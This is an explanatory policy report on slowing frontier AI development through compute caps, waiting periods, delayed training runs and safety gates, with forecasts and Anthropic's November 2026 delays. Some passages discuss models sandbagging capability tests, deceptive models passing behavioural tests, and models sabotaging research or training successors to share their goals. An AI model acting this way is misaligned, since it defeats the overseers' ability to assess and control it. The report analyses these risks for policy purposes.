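Cutting the share of compute spent on making models more capable from 66% to 20% leaves 30% of the original amount. Speed falls to 30% of its original level if *p* is 1, and to about 55% (the square root of 0.30) if *p* is 0.5. The table applies the same calculation to tighter caps, holding the company's total compute constant.

| Share for capability work | Speed if *p* = 1 | Speed if *p* = 0.5 | Time needed for 12 months' progress |
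|---|---|---|---|
| 66% (no cap) | 100% | 100% | 12 months |
| 20% | 30% | 55% | 40 or 22 months |
| 15% | 23% | 48% | 53 or 25 months |
| 10% | 15% | 39% | 79 or 31 months |

No company has yet worked under such a cap, so the choice of exponent relating compute to the speed of progress is a matter of judgment. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If labour stays the same, cutting research compute to 30% of its original level slows software progress to about 58% of its original speed.

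But the labour may fall too, because coding agents also run on chips, and the compute they use for capability research counts against the cap. If agents did all the research labour, and that labour fell in proportion to their compute, the two powers in the formula would add up to 1 and the speed would fall to 30%. So a cap should slow a highly automated company more than one that still relies on people.

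In its work at Anthropic, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the company's acceleration. Tadepalli replies that once AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. He calculates that allowing for this added compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half, which strengthens the case for restricting research compute. His argument depends on how much research compute Anthropic actually added, which a published disclosure would settle.

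### The estimate of a one-year delay

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say they published quickly, without much confidence in any one detail. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

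The AI Futures Project, which published the proposal on its blog, makes forecasts of this kind with its AI Futures Model. The model tracks effective compute, which combines the amount of training compute with the efficiency of the training methods. As effective compute rises, AI systems do more of the research, which raises effective compute faster. A cap weakens this loop by leaving less compute for each round of research. In August the group modelled a stricter cap, with 5% of compute for capability research, and added another 5% to account for the capability gains it expected as a side effect of safety research.

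One input to the model is the amount of effective compute needed to automate programming, which the forecasters are unsure about. They originally estimated it from METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite horizon would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers.

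In August 2026, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that METR's findings at Anthropic implied a 1.7-times speedup had already happened. The group looked for the reason its forecast was wrong but reached no strong conclusion. Its revised methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers.

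Larsen and Dean published their estimate one week after that revision. If the earliest date is right, a cap starting in January would take effect just before the rapid phase, but if the latest is right, companies would spend more than a year under the cap before that phase began. The delay could be quite different in the two cases, so "about a year" is best read as many months, rather than a few days or a decade.

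### Growing compute and better methods

A percentage cap applies to a total that keeps growing. Gan notes that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. At that rate, a company that cut capability work from 66% to 20% of its compute would return to its original number of research chips in about ten months. It would still progress more slowly than without the cap, because by then it would otherwise have had more than three times as many research chips.

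In Gan's formula, growth in compute shortens the delay. Gan assumes a rapid phase that would last 18 months at full speed, and sets *p* to 0.5. Halving the research share then delays the end of that phase by 7.5 months if compute stays constant, but by only 4.1 months if it doubles every six months. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% delays it by about 15 months without growth and 7 with it. With growth, a 15% cap delays it by about 9 months, which is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate. This is weak support for their estimate, because Gan took the 18-month figure from the AI Futures Project.

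The formula also helps explain why most of the delay from a constant cap comes early. Under the 20% cap, the company starts at 55% of its uncapped speed. Near the end of the rapid phase, it moves at 84% of the speed it would have had at the same level of capability without a cap, because it gets there later and owns more chips by then.

One remedy is to tighten the cap as capability rises. The AI Futures Project wants a government to measure the companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the compute shares if progress is too fast. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could detect this by giving the models extra training on the tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability. Auditors could also use AI to search the company's research for signs of it.

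An Effective Altruism Forum post from June 2026, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, instead recommends a hard cap on total compute for research and development. A company could not then increase its research allowance by buying more chips, so a hard cap addresses the problem of growth more directly than a percentage does. It would also stop the company with the most chips from doing the most research. But it might reduce the incentive to build data centres, which some governments would dislike.

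Neither kind of cap prevents people from finding better methods. If a company learns to train an equally good model with half the compute, its cap has in effect doubled. The reply is that researchers find most such methods by running experiments, so a cap also slows the search, though it can't stop it completely. The AI Futures Project accepts that people would keep reducing the compute needed to run models even if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers. Those reductions would also let a company run more research agents within its cap.

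Another worry is that the chips would still be available if a cap ended. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises the AI Futures Project's plan for a deal in which the United States and China would hold back software progress while building up a huge stock of compute. If the deal collapsed, that compute would make the intelligence explosion much faster. A domestic cap carries a smaller version of this risk. A company that went from spending 20% of its compute on research back to 66% would more than triple its research compute overnight without buying anything. But it would have fewer untested discoveries to try on those chips than a company that had delayed only its training runs. elifland and romeo rate caps as about equal to waiting periods, or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

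### Ways around a cap

Leicht writes that input limits are popular because people find them easy to measure and agree on, but that they also seem "fairly easy to game". The simplest way to game them is to misclassify capability research. Larsen and Dean point out that this can happen without a deliberate lie, since staff under pressure to meet a target will tend to settle doubtful cases in their own favour.

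To discourage this, each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 projects from the category for research with little effect on capability. The company would choose them at random, giving larger projects a higher chance of selection. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capability research, 30 independent draws would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If only a fiftieth did, the draws would miss it more than half the time. The sample should expose large abuses and miss small ones, as long as the descriptions are honest.

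A company can also move the work outside its own records. It could pay another firm to generate training data, or to let models practise tasks there, and then buy the graded results. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed requiring companies to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' conversations. Lifland raises the related possibility that researchers could use a competitor's model as ordinary customers. The competitor would correctly record a sale and the researchers' own company would record no compute, so auditors who examined only one company's chips would find nothing wrong. Larsen and Dean want each disclosure to state that the company is not using outside compute in this way.

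Such a statement is more credible if a false one has serious consequences. Larsen and Dean propose first putting the disclosures in the safety frameworks that large developers publish under SB 53, a California law, and later moving them into financial reports or another channel with real liability. Chief executives and boards would then have a reason to investigate their staff before signing. Executives might still lie, or employees might hide work from them.

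Larsen and Dean believe that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a 15% cap might actually be using 21%. In the toy calculation with *p* at 0.5, it would progress about 18% faster than the cap allowed. The same error matters less under a looser cap, so a stricter policy needs more accurate records.

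### Should customers or capability research give up compute for safety?

A regulator who wants more safety research could shift compute to it from capability research, as a cap does, or from customers. Gan compares these two options in an economic model of one company during an 18-month rapid phase. At full speed, the company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

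The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk builds up each month that AI stays at a given level of capability, and part comes with each gain in capability, however slow. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later risk. Taking compute from capability research gives that knowledge more time to grow, but it also prolongs exposure to the monthly risk and makes customers wait for better AI.

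Gan's regulator looks for the lowest risk within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the rapid phase, equal to about two months' worth, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Several assumptions matter a great deal:

- Half of safety learning happens without any dedicated compute. The rest has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.
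- The danger ends when the rapid phase ends.
- A 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan adapted this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and used it to set how productive safety research is.

If customers fund safety research at a constant 14.8% of compute, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. It falls to 51% under the best schedule Gan found, which starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5% by the midpoint of capability growth. Spending early works better because early knowledge protects against nearly all the later risk, and because compute costs customers less at the start, when models are weaker.

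Early safety spending roughly halves the total risk over time at both starting levels, although the probability of catastrophe falls by more percentage points at the higher level (from 75% to 51%) than at the lower one (from 25% to 14%). Gan calculates this probability as 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the total risk, which falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. The model can't be used to determine which starting risk is right, and Gan describes the percentages as the consequences of other people's judgments, not as estimates.

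At these settings, taking the compute from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research. Customers would lose a lot if the rapid phase ended later, because Gan assumes that the chips used for capability research then become available to serve them. When capability research takes more than 64% of compute, however, Gan's rule favours taking the compute from there, since moving one percentage point away from a large share causes less delay. Larsen and Dean's example company, at 66%, is just over that threshold. Anthropic may be too, since 73% or more of its compute spending did not go to paying customers, but that figure includes free users and internal use.

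It also favours cutting capability research if society will accept a larger loss of services. If customers can lose about a third of their services, the best schedule that cuts only those services leaves the risk at 36%. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers the risk to 34%, or to 28% if customers could never have used the chips freed from research at the end.

These results don't transfer directly to Larsen and Dean's reallocation, which gives most of the freed compute to customers and only a small part to safety research. In Gan's model, slowing capability research lowers the risk only if safety knowledge grows fast enough in the extra time. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as he assumes, slowing capability research without adding to safety research would raise the total risk, because the longer exposure would outweigh what researchers learned.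 A cap that sends most of the freed compute to customers therefore depends heavily on safety research being productive enough.

Gan also tested the effect of making a regulator fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. If safety research does not improve capability, choosing in advance raises the probability of catastrophe by less than a third of a percentage point compared with the best informed choice. If it might improve capability, the increase can reach 5.9 percentage points at the main budget. Learning whether it does would eliminate that increase, but learning whether safety research is unusually unproductive would not reduce it.

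## Waiting periods and delayed training runs

Under a waiting period, a company that has trained a model markedly more capable than its last one may not use the new model to improve later models until a fixed time has passed. Its researchers can keep using the older models in the meantime. A compute cap instead limits how many chips the company may use for capability research.

In November Amodei proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes him calling the wait a "control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Amodei describes the use of AI in AI research as a spectrum. At one end, models have for years helped Anthropic make its chips' calculations more efficient and write code for filtering data. At the other end, models would run the whole process without people, which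 he thinks would be dangerous. He wants a principled way to draw a line before that point.

### How a wait lengthens each turn of the loop

Suppose a company uses Model 1 in its research. It finishes training Model 2 on day 0 and wants to build Model 3. A rule bars the company from using Model 2 for research until day 60, so its researchers use Model 1 until then. The table uses made-up figures to compare an early stage, when people do most of the research, with a later one, when AI does.

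| | People do most of the research | AI does most of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build Model 3 if Model 2 helps from day 0 | 180 days | 60 days |
| Speed of research with Model 1 instead | 90% | 50% |
| Progress by day 60 | 54 days' worth | 30 days' worth |
| Work left when Model 2 joins | 126 days' worth | 30 days' worth |
| Model 3 finished | Day 186 | Day 90 |
| Delay | 6 days (3%) | 30 days (50%) |

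The delay to Model 3 is shorter than the wait because research never stops:

delay = wait × (1 − *s*)

Here *s* is the speed of research with the older model divided by its speed with the newer one. The formula applies as long as researchers can't finish the next model before the wait ends.

The same 60-day wait slows the company much more at the later stage, for two reasons. By then AI does most of the research, so using a slightly older model slows nearly all of it, rather than being the small handicap it was when people did most of the work. New generations also follow each other faster, so delays occur more often and each is longer relative to the time it takes to build a model.

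If a model could build its successor in ten days, the company might finish several new models during one 60-day wait. But it would have to build them all with the same older model, because none of the new ones could help yet. However fast the research became, each new model would have to wait at least 60 days before contributing to it.

### What starts the clock, and what the rule blocks

The proposals differ in their rules as well as in the length of the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes blocking almost all internal use of a new model and requiring safety testing during the wait. The AI Futures Project's August proposal would let researchers use only models that had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. A freeze would bar any model above a set level of capability from helping with AI research.

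| Rule | What starts the clock | What the rule blocks | What it exempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | The end of training, for a model with significantly greater capabilities | Use of the model to make future frontier models more capable | Other uses |
| Wait of 10 days, possibly rising to 90, with testing | The day the developer files the model's fingerprint with an auditor | All internal use | Safety testing, further training of the same model, and emergencies |
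| Minimum age of about nine months | The end of training, for every model | Any part in AI research | Ideally testing, safety research and monitoring |
| Capability freeze | Nothing; the block lasts until someone raises the level | Any part in AI research, for models above the level | Ideally the same as for the minimum age |

The fingerprint in the 10-day rule is a hash, a short code computed from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Changing the weights changes the hash, so an auditor who has the hash can later confirm that the model in use is the one the company filed, without keeping a copy of the model.

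Companies save versions of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Under annawang's rule, each checkpoint has its own waiting period, during which training continues. If the rule also blocked training of the next checkpoint, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Halting training would also let improvements in methods accumulate unused.

Someone has to decide when a new model is different enough to need a wait. If a rule covers only large improvements over the previous model, a company could make ten small improvements in a row and never trigger it. The 10-day rule avoids this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait, so small gains add up. It also exempts models below a minimum level of capability and penalises developers who wrongly claim to be exempt. Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" would need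 a definition like this before an agency could enforce it.

In an emergency, an auditor could let the developer release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident. For example, the developer might have just trained a corrected model that could counter a harmful one already causing damage. The body that sets the standards would then confirm or revoke the permission.

Blocking all internal use, rather than only research, addresses more dangers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that staff could misuse an unreleased model, that the model itself could cause harm inside the company, and that merely storing a powerful model's weights creates a risk of theft. A wait before internal use gives the company time to look for dangerous behaviour, but it does not reduce the risk of theft, because the weights already exist.

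Ten days is short for safety testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most serious risks, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before OpenAI released it in 2025, and spent about three of those weeks actively testing it. annawang expects the wait to grow because problems involving swarms of agents, long tasks or a model's memory take longer to appear.

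The nine-month rule is in effect a much longer wait that applies to every model, however small the improvement. If it covered models already in use, researchers would have to go back to nine-month-old models on the day it began. A freeze at a constant level would become stricter over time, because companies would keep training better models that their researchers couldn't use. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could sustain a constant level by itself only if the level were fairly high.

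### Who may use a new model during the wait

A company that can't yet use its new model for research may still be able to sell it. The public would then get to use the model before the company's researchers do, reversing the usual order. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, because society would have more time to respond to a new capability before it sped up research.

If a waiting period applies only to a developer's internal use of a model, a competitor could buy access on the first day and use the model for its own research while the developer waits. elifland and romeo distinguish such lags from "uniform" lags, which also apply to outside use. A uniform lag would close this loophole, but customers would have to wait too. A rule could instead let outsiders use the model for anything except AI research, but the developer would then have to work out what its customers were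 doing with it.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a note on a Substack newsletter, warns against delaying a model's public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. If a company delays only the public release, its staff may have models several steps ahead of anything outsiders have seen, and can use them to move further ahead. When the note was published, Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from the public for four months.

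### Anthropic's three delays of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The company had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

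Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and said the wait might grow longer.

The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm. Constantin reports that some launches slipped as a result. The pause has no fixed length and ends when Anthropic judges the classifiers good enough. By itself, it leaves Anthropic's researchers free to use the models, an arrangement that *Beware delaying public deployment* criticises. The 14-day wait slightly reduces this problem.

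In recent months Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior capability leads. Losing them should slow capability research too, though how much depends on how much of their work agents can now do. The transfers also partly address the worry that a company might do nothing useful for safety during a delay.

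### How much time each delay would gain

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much the waits would delay two milestones. One is an AI system as good as the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research. The other is a system that could do nearly all white-collar work.

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
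|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The same model produced the estimate of only two or three days for the six-week pretraining delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low, but he expects the 14-day wait to matter more if Anthropic keeps it throughout the period of rapid progress. The 14-day wait would also give the company practice with the technique.

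The 60 to 90-day wait adds another 1.5 to 3 months between full automation of research and automation of white-collar work. AI does all the research during this period, so having to use older models slows research the most, as in the right-hand column of the earlier example.

These figures are medians of wide distributions, and they depend on favourable assumptions. For the longer wait, Lifland assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, which he called generous. Amodei's rule would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so companies could use smaller improvements in research immediately and the real delay would be shorter.

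Gould and Bostock separately ran the same forecasting model as Lifland. In their runs, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. These results agree well with Lifland's, but they are not independent evidence about how AI will develop, because an error in the model's estimate of how much a newer AI system speeds up research would skew both sets of results in the same direction.

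They attribute the modest delay to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest. In the formula above, *s* stays close to 1 for much of the period. The total still exceeds 60 days because the company loses some time in each generation, and each late model delays the next.

In his September essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. A 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a full year would require a wait of nearly six months. It would probably require more, because longer waits seem to bring diminishing returns. The 14-day wait is 23% as long as the 60-day one but produced 29% of its delay. The nine-month rule looks closer to what Amodei's goal requires than the wait he proposed. Lifland also recommends a longer wait, and Amodei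 would let an agency increase his substantially.

### Software overhang, and why a late training run gains so little

When a company postpones a training run, researchers continue to test designs, improve training methods and generate data, and the postponed run can use the results. The AI Futures Project calls the unused improvements that build up in the meantime a software overhang.

A rough calculation shows how a six-week wait can set research back by only a few days. Suppose the postponed run would have taken twelve weeks. If Anthropic's compute grew at the rate Gan found for its spending on compute, the company would have about 17% more after six weeks. If its methods also became 14% more efficient, training would be about a third faster and take nine weeks instead of twelve, so the model would arrive three weeks late. During those three weeks, the researchers would have to use an older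 model. If that made them 10% slower, they would lose about two days of progress.

The method gains and the 10% are guesses, so the closeness of this result to Lifland's estimate doesn't show that either is right. But the result does show that a delayed run slows research mainly by depriving researchers of the model for a while. The delay doesn't restrict the rest of their work.

According to Lotz, Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other. This is compatible with Lifland's figure of two or three days, since Amodei was describing Anthropic's position among its competitors. A company that starts a model six weeks late can lose much of its commercial lead while hardly changing the date at which anyone develops a dangerous model.

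When a longer halt on training ends, a company can apply all its accumulated improvements in one run, so the next model may be a much bigger jump than the last. Safety researchers would have had no intermediate models to study. Lifland also points out that China might steal the unused methods, or they might spread in other ways, and anyone who obtained them could use them without waiting.

How bad this gets depends on how the delay ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which is about limits on training compute, argues that a restriction leads to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades it and progress can then catch up with where it would have been. A postponed training run meets the first condition because the company plans to start it all at once. A rule that allowed somewhat larger runs each month would avoid the sudden jump.

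Whether progress can catch up depends on how much researchers can learn without large runs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year. If this continues, a halt that also blocked large experiments would leave a smaller overhang, because researchers would find fewer improvements in the meantime. Halting only the final run would let them continue nearly all of that research.

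A waiting period can also leave an overhang, though of a different kind. The company has a better model that its researchers are not yet allowed to use, and if the rule ended suddenly, they could switch to it the same day. Under a 60-day wait, they would gain at most two months of model improvements at once. Under a nine-month wait, they could gain nine months of improvements, and a freeze that had lasted for years could leave an even larger gap.

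### Waiting periods compared with compute caps

A cap takes effect immediately, because a company that has to move chips out of capability research runs fewer experiments that week, whether people or models design them. A 60-day wait that applies only to new models has no effect until the company trains one, and little effect after that while people still do most of the research. If AI were to become dangerous within a few months, a cap would gain more time than the wait would.

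A waiting period keeps slowing research for longer than a constant percentage cap on research compute. Companies keep buying chips, so the cap allows more research each year, but a 60-day wait stays the same length however many chips a company has. The AI Futures Project expects a minimum age for research models to allow faster progress than its proposal to reserve compute for customers and safety when capabilities are low, and slower progress when they are high. More of the delay would therefore come when the risk is greater. The minimum age would also postpone the point at which models doing AI research are capable enough to sabotage it, or to train their successors to share their goals.

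People who doubt that AI progress will run away may find a wait easier to accept than a cap. If they are right and AI gives researchers only modest help, companies will lose little by using a slightly older model. The wait will set them back significantly only if AI greatly speeds up research. A cap takes away most of a company's research chips in either case.

To check a waiting period, an auditor must compare two dates and also establish which model did which work, which makes the check harder than it first looks. According to Lifland, this involves accounting for all the company's compute, making sure no internal job runs a restricted model, and telling internal jobs from customers' jobs. The auditor must also check that the company doesn't get its research done through the public version of its own model or through a competitor's model.

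Both policies require much of the same record-keeping. Larsen and Dean say that their compute disclosures could also verify a wait, because the log would record which model handled each internal request. A wait requires someone to decide whether a model's task counts as AI research, but it doesn't require converting chip-hours into a common unit.

Hidden compute may be a bigger problem for a waiting period than for a cap. If a company conceals 2% of its chips, it exceeds its cap by at most two percentage points. During a waiting period, the same 2% could run the newest model as an adviser to the whole research staff, which might give them much of the model's benefit. Exempting safety research creates a similar loophole, because the new model could suggest methods that also improve capability. The AI Futures Project suggests dropping the exemptions if they prove too easy to abuse, or allowing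 AI-assisted safety research only within a fixed share of compute and requiring the company to publish the results.

A cap benefits customers by freeing chips, most of which Larsen and Dean would use to serve them. A waiting period doesn't free any chips, but customers can still get the new model immediately if the wait applies only to research. Both policies delay the models after that. A waiting period reduces the company's revenue only if the company can't sell the model in the meantime, but it also keeps the company from using its best model for research until the wait ends.

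The two policies cover each other's weaknesses fairly well. If a company only had to wait, it could partly make up for its older model by running more copies of it, which a cap would prevent. A wait would also stop a company under a cap from putting its newest model to work on the remaining chips straight away. In a response to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who prefers blocking internal use to moving compute, elifland and romeo favour combining the policies for the cap's immediate effect and the wait's longer-term benefits. They consider the choice between the two close enough that supporters should push for one if it is much easier to get adopted.

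## Rules that hold development back until a safety condition is met

A safety gate bars a developer from taking the next step with a model, which could be training it, using it internally or releasing it, until somebody accepts that the model is safe enough. A waiting period instead ends on a set date. annawang's proposal for delays before internal use allows for either kind of ending. A gate combines pacing and standards. The company can open it through its own safety work, as with any standard, but until then it can hold back development as firmly as a pause.

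### From threshold to decision

Whoever writes the rule first chooses a capability threshold, such as the ability to carry out a research project from start to finish without human help. The company periodically tests its models against the threshold. Once a model reaches it, the company must show that its safeguards are adequate for a model that capable. A judge, who might be the company's own board, an outside auditor or a government agency, then accepts or rejects the company's case. If the judge rejects it, the company must improve the safeguards and apply again.

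The threshold has to be below the level of real danger, because capability keeps growing between tests. Suppose the length of task a model can complete doubles every three and a half months, and the company tests every three months. Task length could then grow by a factor of 1.8 between tests, or 3.3 if progress were twice as fast. Task length is only a rough stand-in for danger, but the margin between the threshold and real danger has to widen as progress speeds up, so the people who set it need to forecast the acceleration they are worried about.

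They also have to decide which step the gate blocks.

| Step blocked | What the judge can examine | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Forecasts based on smaller and older models | The new model may be more capable than anyone forecast |
| Internal use | The trained model | Thieves could take the weights, which already exist |
| Public release | The trained model and the record of its internal use | The company may already be using the model to build the next one |

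In his November essay, Amodei asked for a risk assessment at both of the earlier points. According to Lifland, who quotes the passage, the assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security, and companies would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes three capacities that safe development depends on: making each new level of capability safe, estimating the risk, and holding development back when necessary. A regulator needs only the third to impose a fixed wait, but needs all three to run a gate. If the risk estimates are poor, dangerous models get through, and if safety research is slow, the gate may stay shut for years.

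### What a safety case has to prove

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write them for regulators. A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until a test, a calculation or an inspection can support each one. For an AI model, the broad claim might be that it will not sabotage the code it writes for the company's researchers. The company could argue that the model isn't capable of serious sabotage, that monitoring would catch any attempt, or that the model has no tendency to attempt it.

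The argument that a model is too weak to do serious damage is the easiest to support, but it stops working as models improve. If regulators set the threshold near the point where a model could do such damage, a company whose model crosses it has to rely on its monitoring or on the model's tendency to behave safely.

It is very hard to prove that a model has good intentions. Suppose the judges start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model secretly pursues its own goals, and the rule allows only 1%. They would need evidence about 25 times as likely to appear if the model is honest as if it is deceptive. Ordinary behavioural tests provide much weaker evidence, because a deceptive model has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test. If such a model passed half the time and an honest one always passed, a pass would lower the chance of deception only from 20% to 11%. More tests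 of the same kind might add little, since a model that recognised one test would probably recognise the next.

Better methods for examining a model's internal workings could supply stronger evidence, and Amodei lists them among the things that keeping control depends on. Companies may also ask AI models to do much of the safety work, in which case the judges need some assurance that those models did it honestly. Westover expects that, for now, safety cases for dangerous models will rest on "unprincipled judgements".

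### The case for gates

Amodei supports gates because he thinks the danger from AI depends on how carefully a company trains a model, and on whether it is willing, or obliged, to hold the model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". A gate would require every company to make one of those choices, which is to hold back a model when its safeguards are not good enough. As Lifland quotes him, he would block models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

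The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this assumes too much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models, apart from their economic and social effects, but doubts that the same approach will work for superintelligence. Lifland also doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system.

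How much a gate would slow development depends on whether Amodei or Lifland is right, so the two men could support the same bill while expecting almost opposite results. A careful company might lose weeks or months at each threshold if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is, the gate could block development for many years and become the pause that Amodei opposes.

Evan Hubinger would require a model to meet the safety condition before the company uses it internally. According to elifland and romeo, he has mostly discussed the idea as part of a system of risk assessments. The company could not use a particular model in its work while the assessors were worried about that model.

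A rule of this kind can allow some uses of a model while holding back others. In older comments on company safety policies, Hubinger suggested a threshold for a model's ability to correct its own mistakes. Once a model passed that threshold, its developer would restrict it to uses whose scaffolding the developer could test in advance. Scaffolding is the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, and it can make the model more capable than it was in the original tests. A company might therefore approve a model for checking code, for example, long before approving it to run experiments unsupervised.

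The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes an "if-then" version of pacing that would take effect only if the riskiest kinds of automated research crossed a threshold. The government would then encourage companies to move staff and compute into spreading existing models or making further automation safer, including by strengthening society's defences. Because IFP proposes incentives rather than prohibitions, its plan is less strict than the gates Amodei and Hubinger favour. It also doesn't require a safety case, though the safety work would be meant to let automated research continue.

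IFP hopes that concrete thresholds will help people compromise, because many disagreements about pacing come from different predictions. Someone who thinks full automation will keep progress on its current trend could accept a limit that applies only if progress accelerates dramatically, since they expect it never to take effect. Compromise gets harder once people have to choose the threshold. IFP leaves open whether the threshold should depend on the speed of progress or on particular capabilities, and how much time policymakers would have to act if progress stayed exponential.

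IFP also wants near-term policies to avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. Thresholds can easily create that disadvantage, because a company that tests thoroughly will discover sooner that it has crossed one and will slow down while careless companies carry on. Having outsiders run the same tests on every company would reduce the problem. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, to write guidelines for managing rapid growth in capability, and asks Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

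Leicht describes pacing as going faster when people are comfortable with "security and resilience" and slowing down when progress would overwhelm institutions. No company can meet that condition alone, because it can protect its own model weights but can't patch every hospital's software. If a rule held development back until society was resilient enough, a company could do everything in its power and still be held back. IFP's version at least directs some of the freed staff and chips towards improving society's resilience.

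### The AI Futures Project's objections

Westover published his case against gates on the same day as Amodei's November essay. He imagines a "magic box" that correctly predicts whether using a given model in a given way would cause direct harm. He argues that even with such a box, blocking only the models it flagged would be a bad way to set the pace of development.

One reason to slow down now is that competitors and foreign governments find a promise to stop later hard to believe. A company that slows down now makes a real sacrifice, which shows that it is serious. If everyone waits until a model fails the safety assessment, the halt may come as a surprise, with too little time left to reach an international agreement. Westover also worries that, before the assessment, a developer that could lose permission to use its model would have a reason to avoid tests in which the model might misbehave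 and to keep the model from the public. People outside the company would then know less about what the best models can do.

Westover expects real assessors to be lenient, partly because their methods will produce no strong evidence of danger even when the danger is high. Companies would then carry on much as before but with official approval, which he calls "safetywashing".

Westover does not think anybody needs a better science of risk to justify slowing down. For him, the Hugging Face break-in and embarrassing security failures at the companies are already enough evidence that full speed is unsafe. As a stopgap, he suggests several limits that officials could apply without judging whether a particular model is safe:

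- Companies could not use models made in the previous six months for AI research.
- They could not use models made after January 2026 for that research at all.
- They could spend no compute on AI research, or only 10% of what they were spending at the end of 2026.

The government could adopt one of these or combine them, and researchers would use the time to develop a proper science of risk assessment. Westover's ideal is a competent body that continually weighs every risk and decides how much and what kind of AI research to allow. He thinks nobody could agree on such a body or write it into law.

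His argument is stronger against relying on gates alone than against having them at all. Lifland, his colleague, supports giving government the power to block models, despite its "many huge problems", because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits on the public's behalf. Mandatory outside testing would also weaken companies' incentive to avoid awkward tests, although it would not make them more willing to release their models.

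Westover himself raises the possibility that current models can't help much in securing a company's systems but later ones could, in which case it might make sense to continue development until they can and then stop.

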